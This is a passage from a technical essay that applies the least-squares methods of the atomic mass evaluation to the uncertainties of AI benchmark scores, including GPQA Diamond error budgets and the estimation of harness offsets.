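AME can multiply a group's uncertainties by a fixed laboratory factor, but it also has rules for errors within a single experiment. A radioactive nuclide often decays to several energy levels of its daughter, and each of these branches gives a value for the same mass difference. If an experiment measures three branches to 5 keV each, the usual formula gives their average an uncertainty of $5/\sqrt{3} \approx 2.9$ keV. But the same detector recorded all three, so an error in its calibration would shift them together. Huang and colleagues therefore keep the smallest single-branch uncertainty, here 5 keV.

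This rule is cautious. If each 5 keV combined 4 keV from the calibration and 3 keV from counting statistics, the correct uncertainty of the average would be $\sqrt{4^2 + 3^2/3} \approx 4.4$ keV. Keeping 5 keV overstates it slightly, while 2.9 keV would be far too small. The evaluators make an exception when poor counting statistics obviously dominate the uncertainty, as in a 1997 measurement of protons from aluminum-23.

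In alpha decay, a nucleus emits a helium nucleus, and it is sometimes unclear whether the remaining nucleus ended up in its ground state or an excited one. If it was excited, the helium nucleus carried away less energy than the full mass difference. When the state is unclear, the evaluators add 50 keV in quadrature, so an uncertainty of 10 keV becomes $\sqrt{10^2+50^2} \approx 51$ keV and the weight falls by a factor of 26. Three of the worst conflicts listed in AME2016, including one among four measurements of osmium-167, were removed from the list after the evaluators increased the uncertainty of an ambiguous transition.

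### An error budget for GPQA Diamond

Most benchmarks offer little to reconcile because only one developer uses them. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) found 231 benchmarks in 139 model releases from 2025, and 63.2% of them appeared in only one developer's releases. GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 four-option science questions, was one of the few in wide use.

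A different set of 198 questions of the same kind would have produced a different score. Like *L2-Bench*, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger set. If a model answers a fraction $p$ of $n$ independent questions correctly, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For a score of 77% on GPQA Diamond,

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.77 \times 0.23}{198}} \approx 0.030,$$

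or 3.0 points. All of this would come from the choice of questions if the model answered each question the same way every time. Usually it doesn't, and then the 3.0 points of a single run also include run-to-run randomness. Let $x$ be the model's chance of answering a given question correctly. Miller's decomposition, written for right-or-wrong answers, is

$$p(1-p) = \mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathrm{E}[x(1-x)],$$

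where the term $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ comes from differences in difficulty between the questions and the other term from chance within each question.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured both kinds of noise over many benchmarks and pairs of models. The values of $x$ roughly followed a beta distribution with parameters $p$ and $1-p$, in which a model gets most questions either nearly always right or nearly always wrong. The variance of this distribution is $p(1-p)/2$, so the two terms are equal. If GPQA Diamond follows the same pattern, the choice of questions and the randomness of a single run each contribute $3.0/\sqrt{2} \approx 2.1$ points.

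Repeated runs reduce only the run-to-run part. Epoch AI says that evaluators usually run benchmarks such as GPQA Diamond 8 to 32 times and average the results. Eight runs reduce the run-to-run part to about 0.7 points and the total to 2.2, but no number of runs brings the total below 2.1. Lowering the temperature does not remove this limit. Miller considers true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature 0 the model always gives its likelier answer, so it either always gets a given question right or always gets it wrong. The run-to-run part disappears, but the variance from the choice of questions triples. In practice, some randomness remains even at temperature 0. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) concludes that random word choice alone does not explain the variation between runs, and names the way providers batch requests as one possible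 cause.

The simple formula can also fail when questions come in groups, such as several about one passage, because they are not independent. On the reading test DROP, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after allowing for the groups and 0.44 without, so the simple formula would give a DROP score about nine times its due weight. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the usual normal approximation below a few hundred questions, and GPQA Diamond has only 198. At a score of 77% this makes little difference, since the approximation gives a 95% interval of 71.1% to 82.9% and the more reliable Wilson formula gives 70.7% to 82.3%. But a model that answers all 198 questions correctly gets a standard error of zero, and hence infinite weight, although Wilson's interval for it starts at 98.1%. The simple formula also gives more weight to the higher of two scores for the same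 model when both are above 50%. A score of 80% gets 20% more weight than one of 74%, because $p(1-p)$ is smaller. An evaluator can avoid this by calculating both uncertainties from a common value of $p$.

Grading adds its own error. For GPQA Diamond, a program usually extracts the chosen letter from the model's answer, and a faulty extraction rule would mark correct answers wrong in every run. Mistakes in the answer key also affect everyone who uses it. According to *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, from the news aggregator backlist, correcting FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, raised the scores but left the rankings broadly similar.

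Grading adds much more uncertainty when another AI model does it. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three AI judges assess 141 responses from a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and their disagreements over particular responses for another 16.7%. In this application and another on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so a weighted mean would give such results 4.5 to 11 times their due weight. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance, and the usual 95% intervals still contained the right value 91% to 93% of the time at the smallest budgets. The simple formula therefore seems a fair starting point for multiple-choice tests but a poor one for tests with AI judges.

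The rest of the uncertainty comes from the setup. Evaluation libraries word the GPQA Diamond prompt differently, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss with several prompts and temperatures and got average scores from 74% to 80%. It did not consider the differences statistically significant with only 198 questions, and saw variation of this size even with an unchanged implementation. For two single runs on the same questions, only the run-to-run parts differ, so the standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{2} \times 2.1 \approx 3.0$ points. A gap of 6 points is then two standard errors, which is unremarkable for the highest and lowest of several settings. But averages over many runs should scatter less, so the experiment does not rule out a setup effect of a few points. On MMLU, Messing's four prompts produced scores between 83.9%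 and 85.3%.

| Source of error | Size | Do more runs reduce it? | Do two laboratories share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | about 2.1 points (GPQA Diamond at 77%) | No | Yes, if they use the same questions |
| Run-to-run randomness | about 2.1 points for one run (same case) | Yes | No |
| Grading | Often small for multiple choice, can dominate with AI judges | Mostly not | If they use the same key and grader |
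| Setup | 1.4-point range over four MMLU prompts | No | If they use the same setup |

Messing counts different harnesses as variants of the prompt, so their effect becomes part of the random error. That suits an average over many harnesses. In an estimate for one reference harness, it would outweigh everything else on some benchmarks, because their scores differ so much between harnesses. The uncertainty of such an estimate only has to cover what the reference doesn't specify or the developer doesn't report, such as the company hosting the model. A simple way to include this would be to add a fixed amount in quadrature, like AME's 50 keV. For example, adding 3 points to an uncertainty of 2.2 gives 3.7 and cuts the score's weight to a little over a third of its original value. The 3 points are made up, and someone would have to measure the right amount for each benchmark.

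### Two laboratories with the same questions

Let two laboratories run a model in the same setup on the same questions. Their scores are

$$y_1 = T + q + r_1, \qquad y_2 = T + q + r_2,$$

where $T$ is the score the model would average over all questions of this kind, $q$ is the error from the particular questions in the benchmark, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the laboratories' own run-to-run errors. In the difference $y_1 - y_2$, the shared error $q$ cancels. In the average it stays at full size, because both laboratories have the same one. With variances $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_r^2$,

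$$\mathrm{Var}(y_1-y_2) = 2\sigma_r^2, \qquad \mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{y_1+y_2}{2}\right) = \sigma_q^2 + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{2}.$$

If two laboratories each average eight runs of GPQA Diamond at about 77%, each score has a standard uncertainty of 2.2 points. Treating the scores as independent gives an uncertainty of 3.2 points for their difference and 1.6 for their average, but the correct values are 1.1 and 2.2. A 3-point gap between the laboratories is therefore almost three standard errors and probably means that their setups differ, though it would look like ordinary noise if their errors were independent. Adding laboratories barely reduces the uncertainty of the average. With ten of them, the usual formula gives 0.7 points, but the true uncertainty is still 2.1.

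The question error $q$ affects every score equally, so it should not affect the weights. A laboratory with eight runs should get eight times the weight of a laboratory with one, but weighting by their total uncertainties of 2.2 and 3.0 points would give it only 1.8 times as much. Errors in the setup would bring the correct ratio closer to one. A sensible procedure is to weight the scores using only the errors that differ between laboratories, then add the question error once at the end. AME's rule for decay branches likewise keeps averaging from shrinking an error that all the results share.

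Whether to add the question error depends on what is being estimated. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. The fixed-question accuracy has no question error, so its uncertainty is smaller. In NIST's analysis of 22 models on benchmarks including GPQA Diamond, some pairs of models may differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider set. An estimate of a model's ability in science must therefore include the question error, which is optional when the aim is only to reconcile published scores.

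The same questions also tend to be hard for different models, so part of the question error cancels when evaluators compare models. Wang's example is HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions. Two models scoring around 50% normally have to be 11 points apart for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Comparing them question by question and averaging repeated answers reduce this to between 2 and 4 points.

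### Developers' scores against Epoch AI's

Epoch AI compared GPQA Diamond scores reported for eight developers' models with the results of its own runs.

| Model | Reported | Epoch AI | Epoch AI's standard error | Difference (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 2.2 | +1.2 |
| Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 3.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 | +2.8 |
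| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 2.6 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 2.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | 2.7 | −2.7 |

For each model, Epoch AI divided the difference by its own standard error. None of the results exceeded 1, and significance requires 1.96, so Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. Epoch AI assigned no error to the developer's score, which makes the test too strict. It also counted the question error, although both sides used the same questions, and this makes the test too lenient.

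The leniency seems to matter more. If the errors in the test were right, the squares of the eight ratios should add up to about 8. They add up to 3.0, which gives a consistency factor of about 0.6, and chance would produce a sum this low only about 7% of the time. Giving the developers an independent error of the same size would halve the sum and make chance an even less likely explanation. Shared questions are the obvious explanation. Evaluators may also keep correcting their setup until they match a known score. Epoch AI describes doing something like this when it tests models through outside hosts, and scores that agree for this reason are not independent evidence.

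Testing the models one at a time can also miss a small shift common to all of them. The figure for Mistral Large came from a third party, since Mistral had not published one. The other seven reported scores are on average 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's, with a standard error of about 0.4 estimated from the scatter of the differences. Including Mistral changes the average to 0.7 ± 0.6, so the evidence for a common shift is weak. Such a shift would also be compatible with honest reporting, because developers may know better how to run their own models.

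### How often developers publish error bars

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks and found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. There seems to be no similar count for developers' own announcements, but smaller comparisons show a similar pattern. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined safety reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All three included a version of the same virology test, but only Google DeepMind's gave labelled confidence intervals for it. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) asks developers to report an uncertainty and, for full credit, the number of runs.

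When developers do give an uncertainty, it often covers only part of the error. *Jais 3* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic-centered models, gives the mean and standard deviation of three runs for each benchmark. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than 1 point, but on one benchmark with 100 questions the standard deviation averaged 3.1 points. These standard deviations leave out the uncertainty from the choice of questions. A standard deviation from three runs is also very rough, typically off by about half its value, and Wang shows that results for individual questions give a much better estimate. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), which compares models with people on 37 detective-style questions, includes the uncertainty from sampling both questions and people. Its best estimate puts GPT-5 at the 98th percentile of human performance, with a 95% lower confidence bound at the 86th.

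Unlabelled error bars can also mislead an evaluator. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (Arawjo, 2026) finds that the error bars in AI companies' charts almost always show one standard error, often without a clear label, while METR's show 95% intervals. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors each way, so an evaluator who mistakes one kind for the other gets the score's weight wrong by a factor of $1.96^2 \approx 3.8$. If a developer publishes no uncertainty, an evaluator can calculate the sampling error from the score and the number of questions. If the number of runs is unknown, it is safer to assume one, which for a score of 77% on GPQA Diamond gives a standard error of 3.0 points instead of the 2.2 that eight runs would justify.

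## Solving a network of comparisons by least squares

An evaluator can average scores directly if they all come from the reference harness. To use a score from another harness, the evaluator has to link it to the reference through models that ran in both. Mass evaluators have the same problem, because most of their measurements relate two nuclides instead of giving one mass. They write each measurement as an equation and solve all the equations together.

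### Three measurements of two masses

Let $x$ and $y$ be the masses of two nuclides, in keV above a reference nuclide of exactly known mass. Three invented measurements give

$$x = 10 \pm 1, \qquad y = 25 \pm 2, \qquad y - x = 12 \pm 1.$$

The direct measurements put the nuclides 15 keV apart and the third puts them 12 keV apart, so no pair of masses fits all three.

Two values of $x$ can be averaged correctly if they have no measurement in common. Subtracting 12 from 25 gives a second value for $x$, 13 ± 2.24, which is independent of the original 10 ± 1, so their weighted mean of 10.5 ± 0.91 is correct. In a larger network, different routes to the same value usually share measurements. Suppose an evaluator first improves $y$ to 23 ± 1.15 by the same kind of averaging, then subtracts 12 to get $x = 11$ and averages this with the original 10. The result, 10.3 ± 0.84, is wrong and its uncertainty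 is too small, because the improved $y$ already depends on both the 10 and the 12. Audi warns against averaging over links for this reason.

The adjustment uses each measurement once. The coefficients of $x$ and $y$ in the three equations form the matrix $K$, the measured values form the column $q$, and the weights form the diagonal matrix $W$:

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad q = \begin{pmatrix} 10 \\ 25 \\ 12 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.25 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

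Each row of $K$ corresponds to a measurement and each column to a mass. The row for a nuclear reaction that turns A and a into b and B has $+1$ for A and a, $-1$ for b and B, and zeros for every other nuclide, so almost all the entries in AME's matrix are zero.

The best masses are those that minimize

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(x-10)^2}{1^2} + \frac{(y-25)^2}{2^2} + \frac{(y-x-12)^2}{1^2}.$$

At the minimum, the derivatives with respect to $x$ and $y$ are both zero. Dividing them by 2 gives

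$$(x-10) - (y-x-12) = 0, \qquad \tfrac{1}{4}(y-25) + (y-x-12) = 0,$$

which simplify to

$$2x - y = -2, \qquad -x + 1.25y = 18.25.$$

These are the normal equations. For a network of any size they read

$$K^{T}WK\,m = K^{T}Wq,$$

where $m$ is the column of unknown masses and $K^T$ is $K$ with its rows and columns exchanged. Huang and colleagues call the matrix $K^TWK$ the normal matrix, $A$. Here its determinant is $2 \times 1.25 - 1 = 1.5$, so the solution is

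$$\bar m = A^{-1}K^TWq = \frac{1}{1.5}\begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} -2 \\ 18.25 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 10.5 \\ 23.0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The inverse matrix also gives the uncertainties:

$$A^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.83 & 0.67 \\ 0.67 & 1.33 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The square roots of the diagonal elements are the standard uncertainties, so $x = 10.5 \pm 0.91$ and $y = 23.0 \pm 1.15$. The 0.67 is the covariance of the two masses. It is positive because the third measurement compares them, so if $x$ is too high, $y$ probably is too. The uncertainty of their difference must include this covariance, which gives $12.5 \pm \sqrt{0.83 + 1.33 - 2 \times 0.67} = 12.5 \pm 0.91$. Treating the masses as independent would give an uncertainty of 1.47. AME's evaluators publish the full list of correlations online so that users can calculate the uncertainties of such combinations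 correctly.

The adjusted values differ from the measurements by 0.5, −2 and 0.5 keV, so chi-square is $0.25 + 1 + 0.25 = 1.5$. With three measurements and two unknown masses there is one degree of freedom, and a chi-square of 1.5 is small enough that the measurements agree acceptably.

The same answer follows from a closed loop. The differences from the reference to $x$, from $x$ to $y$, and from $y$ back to the reference should sum to zero, but the measured values give $10 + 12 - 25 = -3$ keV. The adjustment divides these 3 keV among the measurements in proportion to their squared uncertainties, 1, 1 and 4. It raises the 10 and the 12 by 0.5 keV each and lowers the 25, the least precise measurement, by 2 keV.

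### How much each measurement contributes

Multiplying out $A^{-1}K^TW$ gives the response matrix $R$, which shows how the masses depend on the measured values:

$$\bar x = \tfrac{5}{6}(10) + \tfrac{1}{6}(25) - \tfrac{1}{6}(12), \qquad \bar y = \tfrac{2}{3}(10) + \tfrac{1}{3}(25) + \tfrac{2}{3}(12).$$

Multiplying each of these coefficients by the corresponding element of $K$ gives the flow-of-information matrix. Each entry is the influence of one measurement on one mass. The sum of a measurement's influences is its significance.

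| Measurement | Influence on $x$ | Influence on $y$ | Significance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $x = 10 \pm 1$ | 0.83 | 0 | 0.83 |
| $y = 25 \pm 2$ | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| $y - x = 12 \pm 1$ | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

The influences on each mass add up to 1, so they can be read as shares. The significance of a measurement also equals the squared ratio of its adjusted uncertainty to its original one. For the direct measurement of $y$ this is $1.33/4 = 0.33$, so the network determines $y$ much more precisely than that measurement alone. AME2020 lists up to three of the most influential measurements for each primary mass.

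A measurement with an influence of zero can still affect the result. If the second measurement had been 31 instead of 25, $x$ would have come out 1 keV higher. The matrix assigns the whole indirect route to the third measurement, because that is the link that touches $x$. Someone tracing an error in a mass may therefore have to follow the links several steps back. Likewise, in a table of benchmark scores, a mistake in one model's score could shift the adjusted score of another.

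### From 5,841 measurements to 2,201

Penning traps measure ratios, which the evaluators first have to turn into linear equations. Kankainen, Elomaa and colleagues (2010), in *Mass measurements in the vicinity of the doubly-magic waiting point 56Ni*, show how this works for ions that have each lost one electron. The measured ratio is

$$r = \frac{m - m_e}{m_{\text{ref}} - m_e}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m - r\,m_{\text{ref}} = m_e(1-r).$$

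This would put the measured $r$, with its error, among the coefficients in $K$. They avoid that by introducing a fixed number $C$, the ratio of the two mass numbers (the total numbers of protons and neutrons):

$$m - C\,m_{\text{ref}} = (r-C)\,m_{\text{ref}} + m_e(1-r).$$

The coefficients on the left are now exact, and the right-hand side is used as the measured value. It still contains the reference mass, but multiplied by a very small number. For copper-57 measured against nickel-56, $r = 1.0180024$ and $C = 57/56 = 1.0178571$, so an error of 1 keV in the assumed mass of nickel-56 changes the right-hand side by only 0.00015 keV.

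Kankainen and colleagues measured 17 such ratios among 13 nuclides and added the 13 masses from an earlier AME table, giving 30 equations for 13 unknowns. The reference masses in this region were uncertain by about 0.6 to 2 keV. Because the group measured the nuclides against one another in several combinations, they could improve the reference masses as well as the masses they set out to measure.

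AME2020 has 5,841 valid measurements, and its evaluators shrink the system in two steps before solving it. They first pre-average the data, replacing repeated measurements of one quantity with their weighted mean. This loses no information, because the adjustment would give the same masses either way. The evaluators also count different reactions as repeats if those reactions measure essentially the same mass difference. For example, one reaction turns carbon-14 into boron-14 while lithium-7 becomes beryllium-7, and another does so while a second carbon-14 becomes nitrogen-14. Pre-averaging replaced 2,980 measurements with 1,189 averages, leaving 4,050 data.

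The evaluators then remove the secondary data. If a mass appears in only one equation, some value of that mass will always satisfy the equation exactly, so the equation doesn't affect any other mass. Suppose someone measures a third nuclide, $z$, to be 5 ± 1 keV heavier than $y$. Then $z = 28 \pm 1.53$, while $x$, $y$ and chi-square stay the same. Removing one such equation may leave another mass in only one equation, so the evaluators repeat the step until every remaining mass appears in at least two.

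Huang and colleagues give primary nuclides degree 1 and add one for each further link in the chains they remove. Livermorium-291 has the highest degree, 17, because its mass depends on a long series of alpha decays, some of whose energies are only estimates. Removing the chains takes out 1,849 data and leaves 2,201 primary data for 1,304 primary masses. The fit therefore has 2,201 − 1,304 = 897 degrees of freedom.

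A secondary measurement may be excellent, and it becomes primary if someone measures a second link to the same nuclide. Until then, any error in it carries over in full to the nuclide's calculated mass, and the adjustment cannot detect it.

### Models and harnesses in place of nuclides

For a benchmark, the corresponding equation adds an error to the earlier sum of model level and harness offset:

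$$s_{mh} = a_m + b_h + e_{mh},$$

where $s_{mh}$ now stands for a published score instead of an average over many runs. Raising every level by 5 points and lowering every offset by 5 would leave all the scores unchanged. The evaluator therefore has to set one offset by agreement. If the reference harness has an offset of zero, $a_m$ is simply the model's expected score in the reference harness. The reference plays the part of carbon-12.

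National measurement laboratories already use this equation to compare their standards. In *Evaluation of Measurement Comparisons Using Generalised Least Squares*, Clare, Koo and Davies (2012) write each result as the true value of an object plus a laboratory effect and errors. Their example is a set of seven thermometers that traveled among 15 laboratories. To fix the scale, the participants can set either one laboratory's effect or the average effect to zero. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which separates model and harness effects in scores on medical tasks, sets the average to zero. That works well for a closed experiment in which every model runs in every harness, but in a public table the average would shift whenever someone added a harness, so a fixed reference is better.

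The three-measurement example also works for scores. Let $x$ and $y$ be the levels of two models that one laboratory scored at 10 ± 1 and 25 ± 2 in the reference harness. A second laboratory scored them at 18 and 30 in its own harness, each with an uncertainty of 0.71 points. With $b$ for the second harness's offset, the equations are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} x \\ y \\ b \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 10 \\ 25 \\ 18 \\ 30 \end{pmatrix}.$$

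The solution is $x = 10.5 \pm 0.91$, $y = 23.0 \pm 1.15$ and $b = 7.25 \pm 1.06$, again with a chi-square of 1.5. The levels are unchanged because $b$ cancels from the second laboratory's difference, $30 - 18 = 12 \pm 1$, just as the magnetic field cancels from a ratio measured in a Penning trap.

If the second laboratory had tested two other models, nothing would connect its scores to the reference. Lowering the levels of its models could offset any increase in $b$, so the normal matrix would have no inverse. *Fixed-Effect Regressions on Network Data* (2016) describes the same condition in research on teachers' effects, where two teachers are directly linked only if they have taught a common student.

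With one common model, say the first, the offset is $18 - 10 = 8 \pm 1.22$. But there are as many unknowns as scores, so the equations fit perfectly whatever the scores are. The evaluator can estimate the offset but has no evidence that it applies to other models. With both models in common, the second gives another estimate of the offset, 5 ± 2.12. The two estimates differ by 3 ± 2.45, which is consistent with a single offset, but a difference of 10 would have shown that a single offset doesn't describe the harness.

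Two laboratories can therefore estimate the offset between their harnesses if they share one model, but they can test that estimate only if they share two or more. Laboratories can also be linked indirectly. If laboratory 1 shares a model with laboratory 2, and laboratory 2 shares another with laboratory 3, the evaluator can estimate the offsets among all three. If laboratories 1 and 3 share a further model, the evaluator can also test whether the offsets are consistent, even though no two laboratories share more than one model. In general, a connected network of $N$ scores, $M$ models and $H$ harnesses has $N - (M + H - 1)$ degrees of freedom.

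Suppose the second laboratory also gave a third model 40 ± 0.71, and nobody else tested it. Subtracting the offset gives a level of 32.75 ± 1.27. This is a secondary score, and its uncertainty will shrink if someone measures the offset more precisely. But if the harness suits this model unusually well, the table will be wrong and the adjustment won't reveal the error.

### Percentage points or log-odds

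An offset in percentage points cannot stay constant near the ends of the scale. If a harness raises one model from 60% to 71%, adding the same 11 points to a model at 95% would give it 106%. The usual alternative is to work with log-odds,

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which have no upper or lower limit. Going from 60% to 71% multiplies the odds of success by about 1.63, which adds 0.49 to the log-odds. The same offset raises a model from 95% to 96.9%, or from 5% to 7.9%.

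The uncertainties must also be converted to log-odds. A small uncertainty $\sigma$ in a score $p$ becomes roughly $\sigma/[p(1-p)]$, so an uncertainty of 3 percentage points becomes 0.12 at a score of 50% and 0.63 at 95%. A score of 100% has infinite log-odds and can enter the fit only as a lower limit.

In 2023, the same switch of evaluation code lowered some models' MMLU scores and raised others'. Changing the scale cannot make a single offset fit all these changes, because they have opposite signs on any scale that keeps scores in order.

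*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) offers the best evidence on how well offsets work in practice. It uses public results on SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks done in a computer terminal. It works in log-odds for each task, and adds one term for the AI model, one for the harness and one for their pairing. Bulut held back some of the runs and predicted their scores from the others. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, for held-back runs whose model and harness both appeared in the remaining data. For SWE-bench Verified, it includes only runs whose model and harness did not appear together in that data.

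| Method of prediction | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Add model and harness effects in log-odds | 7.4 | 4.1 |
| Add model and harness effects in percentage points | 13.7 | 12.1 |
| Average the same model's other runs | 7.2 | 4.9 |

The log-odds method clearly beats the percentage-point method, but probably not only because of its scale. For the percentage-point method, Bulut added simple averages instead of solving by least squares. If strong models tend to run in certain harnesses, those harnesses have high averages partly because of the models, so adding the averages counts the models' ability twice. A least-squares fit in percentage points might do much better.

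The last row is a bigger problem for the proposal. Correcting for the harness worked no better than ignoring it on SWE-bench Verified, and it reduced the error by less than a point on Terminal-Bench 2.0. One reason is that the harness mattered much less than the model. Among the SWE-bench runs where models and harnesses overlap enough to separate their effects, the model accounted for 81% of the variance in ability, the harness for 14% and the particular combination of the two for 5%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0 the shares were 88%, 8% and 4%. Statistical tests on both benchmarks rejected the assumption that each harness has a constant offset, though the departures from it were small. A correction may help more on benchmarks such as ARC-AGI-3, where the harness has a larger effect.

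Terminal-Bench 2.0 also allows a check against a reference harness, Terminus 2, in which its developers ran many models. Bulut estimated the models' levels without the Terminus 2 runs, then compared them with the abilities the models showed in those runs. The correlation across 25 models was 0.95. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) had found 0.974 with a similar method, but its estimates included the Terminus 2 runs, so the two sides of that comparison were not independent. A correlation of 0.95 across models of very different ability still allows errors of several points, enough to reverse the order of close competitors.

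### Atomic clocks, a second working network

Physicists who compare atomic clocks use the same method. In *The CIPM list "Recommended values of standard frequencies"*, Margolis, Panfilo and colleagues (2024) combine 105 comparisons to get recommended frequencies for 14 atomic transitions. The reference is caesium, whose frequency defines the second. The comparisons give frequency ratios, and for clocks A, B and C, multiplying A/B by B/C gives A/C. Taking logarithms turns these products into sums, which makes the equations linear, and the logarithms around any closed loop should add up to zero. To guard against mistakes, the group did the calculation three times, using two different algorithms.

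They also handle shared errors more fully than AME does. AME's weight matrix is diagonal, which treats the errors of different measurements as independent. Margolis and Gill (2015), in *Least-squares analysis of clock frequency comparison data*, replace it with the inverse of the full covariance matrix $V$. With AME's symbols, the normal equations become

$$K^TV^{-1}K\,m = K^TV^{-1}q.$$

In a simulated campaign with four clocks, ignoring the correlations gave the measurements too much weight, which biased the frequencies and understated their uncertainties. The later evaluation by Margolis and colleagues included 483 correlation coefficients, 99 of them larger than 0.1 in absolute value.

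Benchmark scores would need similar care. If one laboratory tests models A, B and C with equal precision, the errors in the differences B − A and C − A have a correlation of 0.5 because both include the error in A's score. An evaluator can avoid this correlation by entering the three scores instead of their differences, with an offset for the harness.

Measurements in a well-connected network can still disagree. According to *Yb/Sr optical clock comparison at 2.08E-18 uncertainty over a 1350-km fiber link* (2026), the international conference responsible for the units noted "noticeable inconsistencies" in the worldwide set of frequency ratios this year. Physicists want clocks in different laboratories to agree to within 5 parts in $10^{18}$ before they redefine the second, so they organize joint campaigns to test this. *Coordinated international comparisons between optical clocks connected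 via fiber and satellite links* (2025) reports 38 ratios from one such campaign, together with their correlations.

### How much benchmark scores overlap

AI developers do not coordinate their tests in this way. In the 2025 releases that Baack and colleagues studied, 63.2% of the benchmarks appeared in only one developer's announcements and 38.5% in a single release. Even AIME 2025, a mathematics competition and the most common benchmark, appeared in fewer than half of the releases. The study left out model cards and technical reports, so the real overlap is probably somewhat larger.

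The laboratories must also have tested a model in common, not just used the same benchmark. If two developers each test only their own models on GPQA Diamond, no adjustment can determine the offset between their harnesses. Epoch AI's comparison of its scores with developers' scores on that benchmark provides the missing links, but only one per developer. If each source of reported scores has its own offset, the comparison has 16 scores and 16 unknowns (eight model levels and eight offsets relative to Epoch AI), so the equations would fit perfectly even if half the scores were wrong.

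Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of overlap in *Evaluation Cards*. They collected results for 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, and 98.2% of these had scores from only one party. If each party uses one harness per benchmark, all of those scores are secondary, and an adjustment can neither improve nor check them. In AME2020, by comparison, 54% of the data are primary after pre-averaging. The *Evaluation Cards* collection covers 5,816 models, many of them obscure, so leading models on popular benchmarks are presumably more likely to have scores from several parties.

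Scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of the 181 groups where several organizations had reported comparable scores. Reuel and colleagues did not allow for sampling error, so some of these differences may be due to chance. A more basic obstacle is that none of the collected results for benchmarks that test models as agents included the evaluation plan or the limits on the run. An evaluator who doesn't know which harness and budget produced a score cannot tell which offset belongs in that score's equation.

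Public leaderboards provide better data. Bulut's data for SWE-bench Verified include 166 runs, but 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one harness. Repeatedly removing models with one harness and harnesses with one model, much as AME's evaluators remove secondary data, left 35 runs of 10 models in 10 harnesses, which still gives at least 16 degrees of freedom. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the same procedure kept 98 of 143 runs, with 26 models and 18 harnesses, which gives at least 55 degrees of freedom for 43 unknowns. That is more redundancy per unknown than in AME2020, which has 897 degrees of freedom for 1,304 masses.

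So it is possible to get enough overlap for an adjustment, at least where a benchmark's organizers encourage it. Bulut recommends running every new model in a reference harness and a few strong models in every new harness. A developer with its own harness would need to run at least two models in it that others have already tested in the reference harness, and more for a precise offset. These models should differ in ability and come from different developers, since two similar models could give the same offset even if it is wrong for others.

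## Testing data against each other

Two laboratories can report conflicting results for the same models, just as two sets of measurements can give different values for the same atomic mass. If the differences are much larger than the stated uncertainties allow, some of the data or their uncertainties must be wrong. Mass evaluators use a few closely related statistics to compare the differences with the uncertainties.

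### The statistics and their expected values

The normalized deviation compares one datum with the result of the whole adjustment. For a measured value $q_i$ with standard uncertainty $\sigma_i$ and adjusted value $\bar q_i$, it is

$$v_i = \frac{\bar q_i - q_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

With $x = 10 \pm 1$, $y = 25 \pm 2$ and $y - x = 12 \pm 1$, the adjusted values are 10.5, 23 and 12.5, so the normalized deviations are 0.5, −1 and 0.5. Chi-square is the sum of their squares:

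$$\chi^2 = \sum_i v_i^2 = 1.5.$$

For $Q$ data and $M$ unknowns, chi-square should be about $Q-M$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2(Q-M)}$, if the stated uncertainties are right. The consistency factor is

$$\chi_n = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{Q-M}},$$

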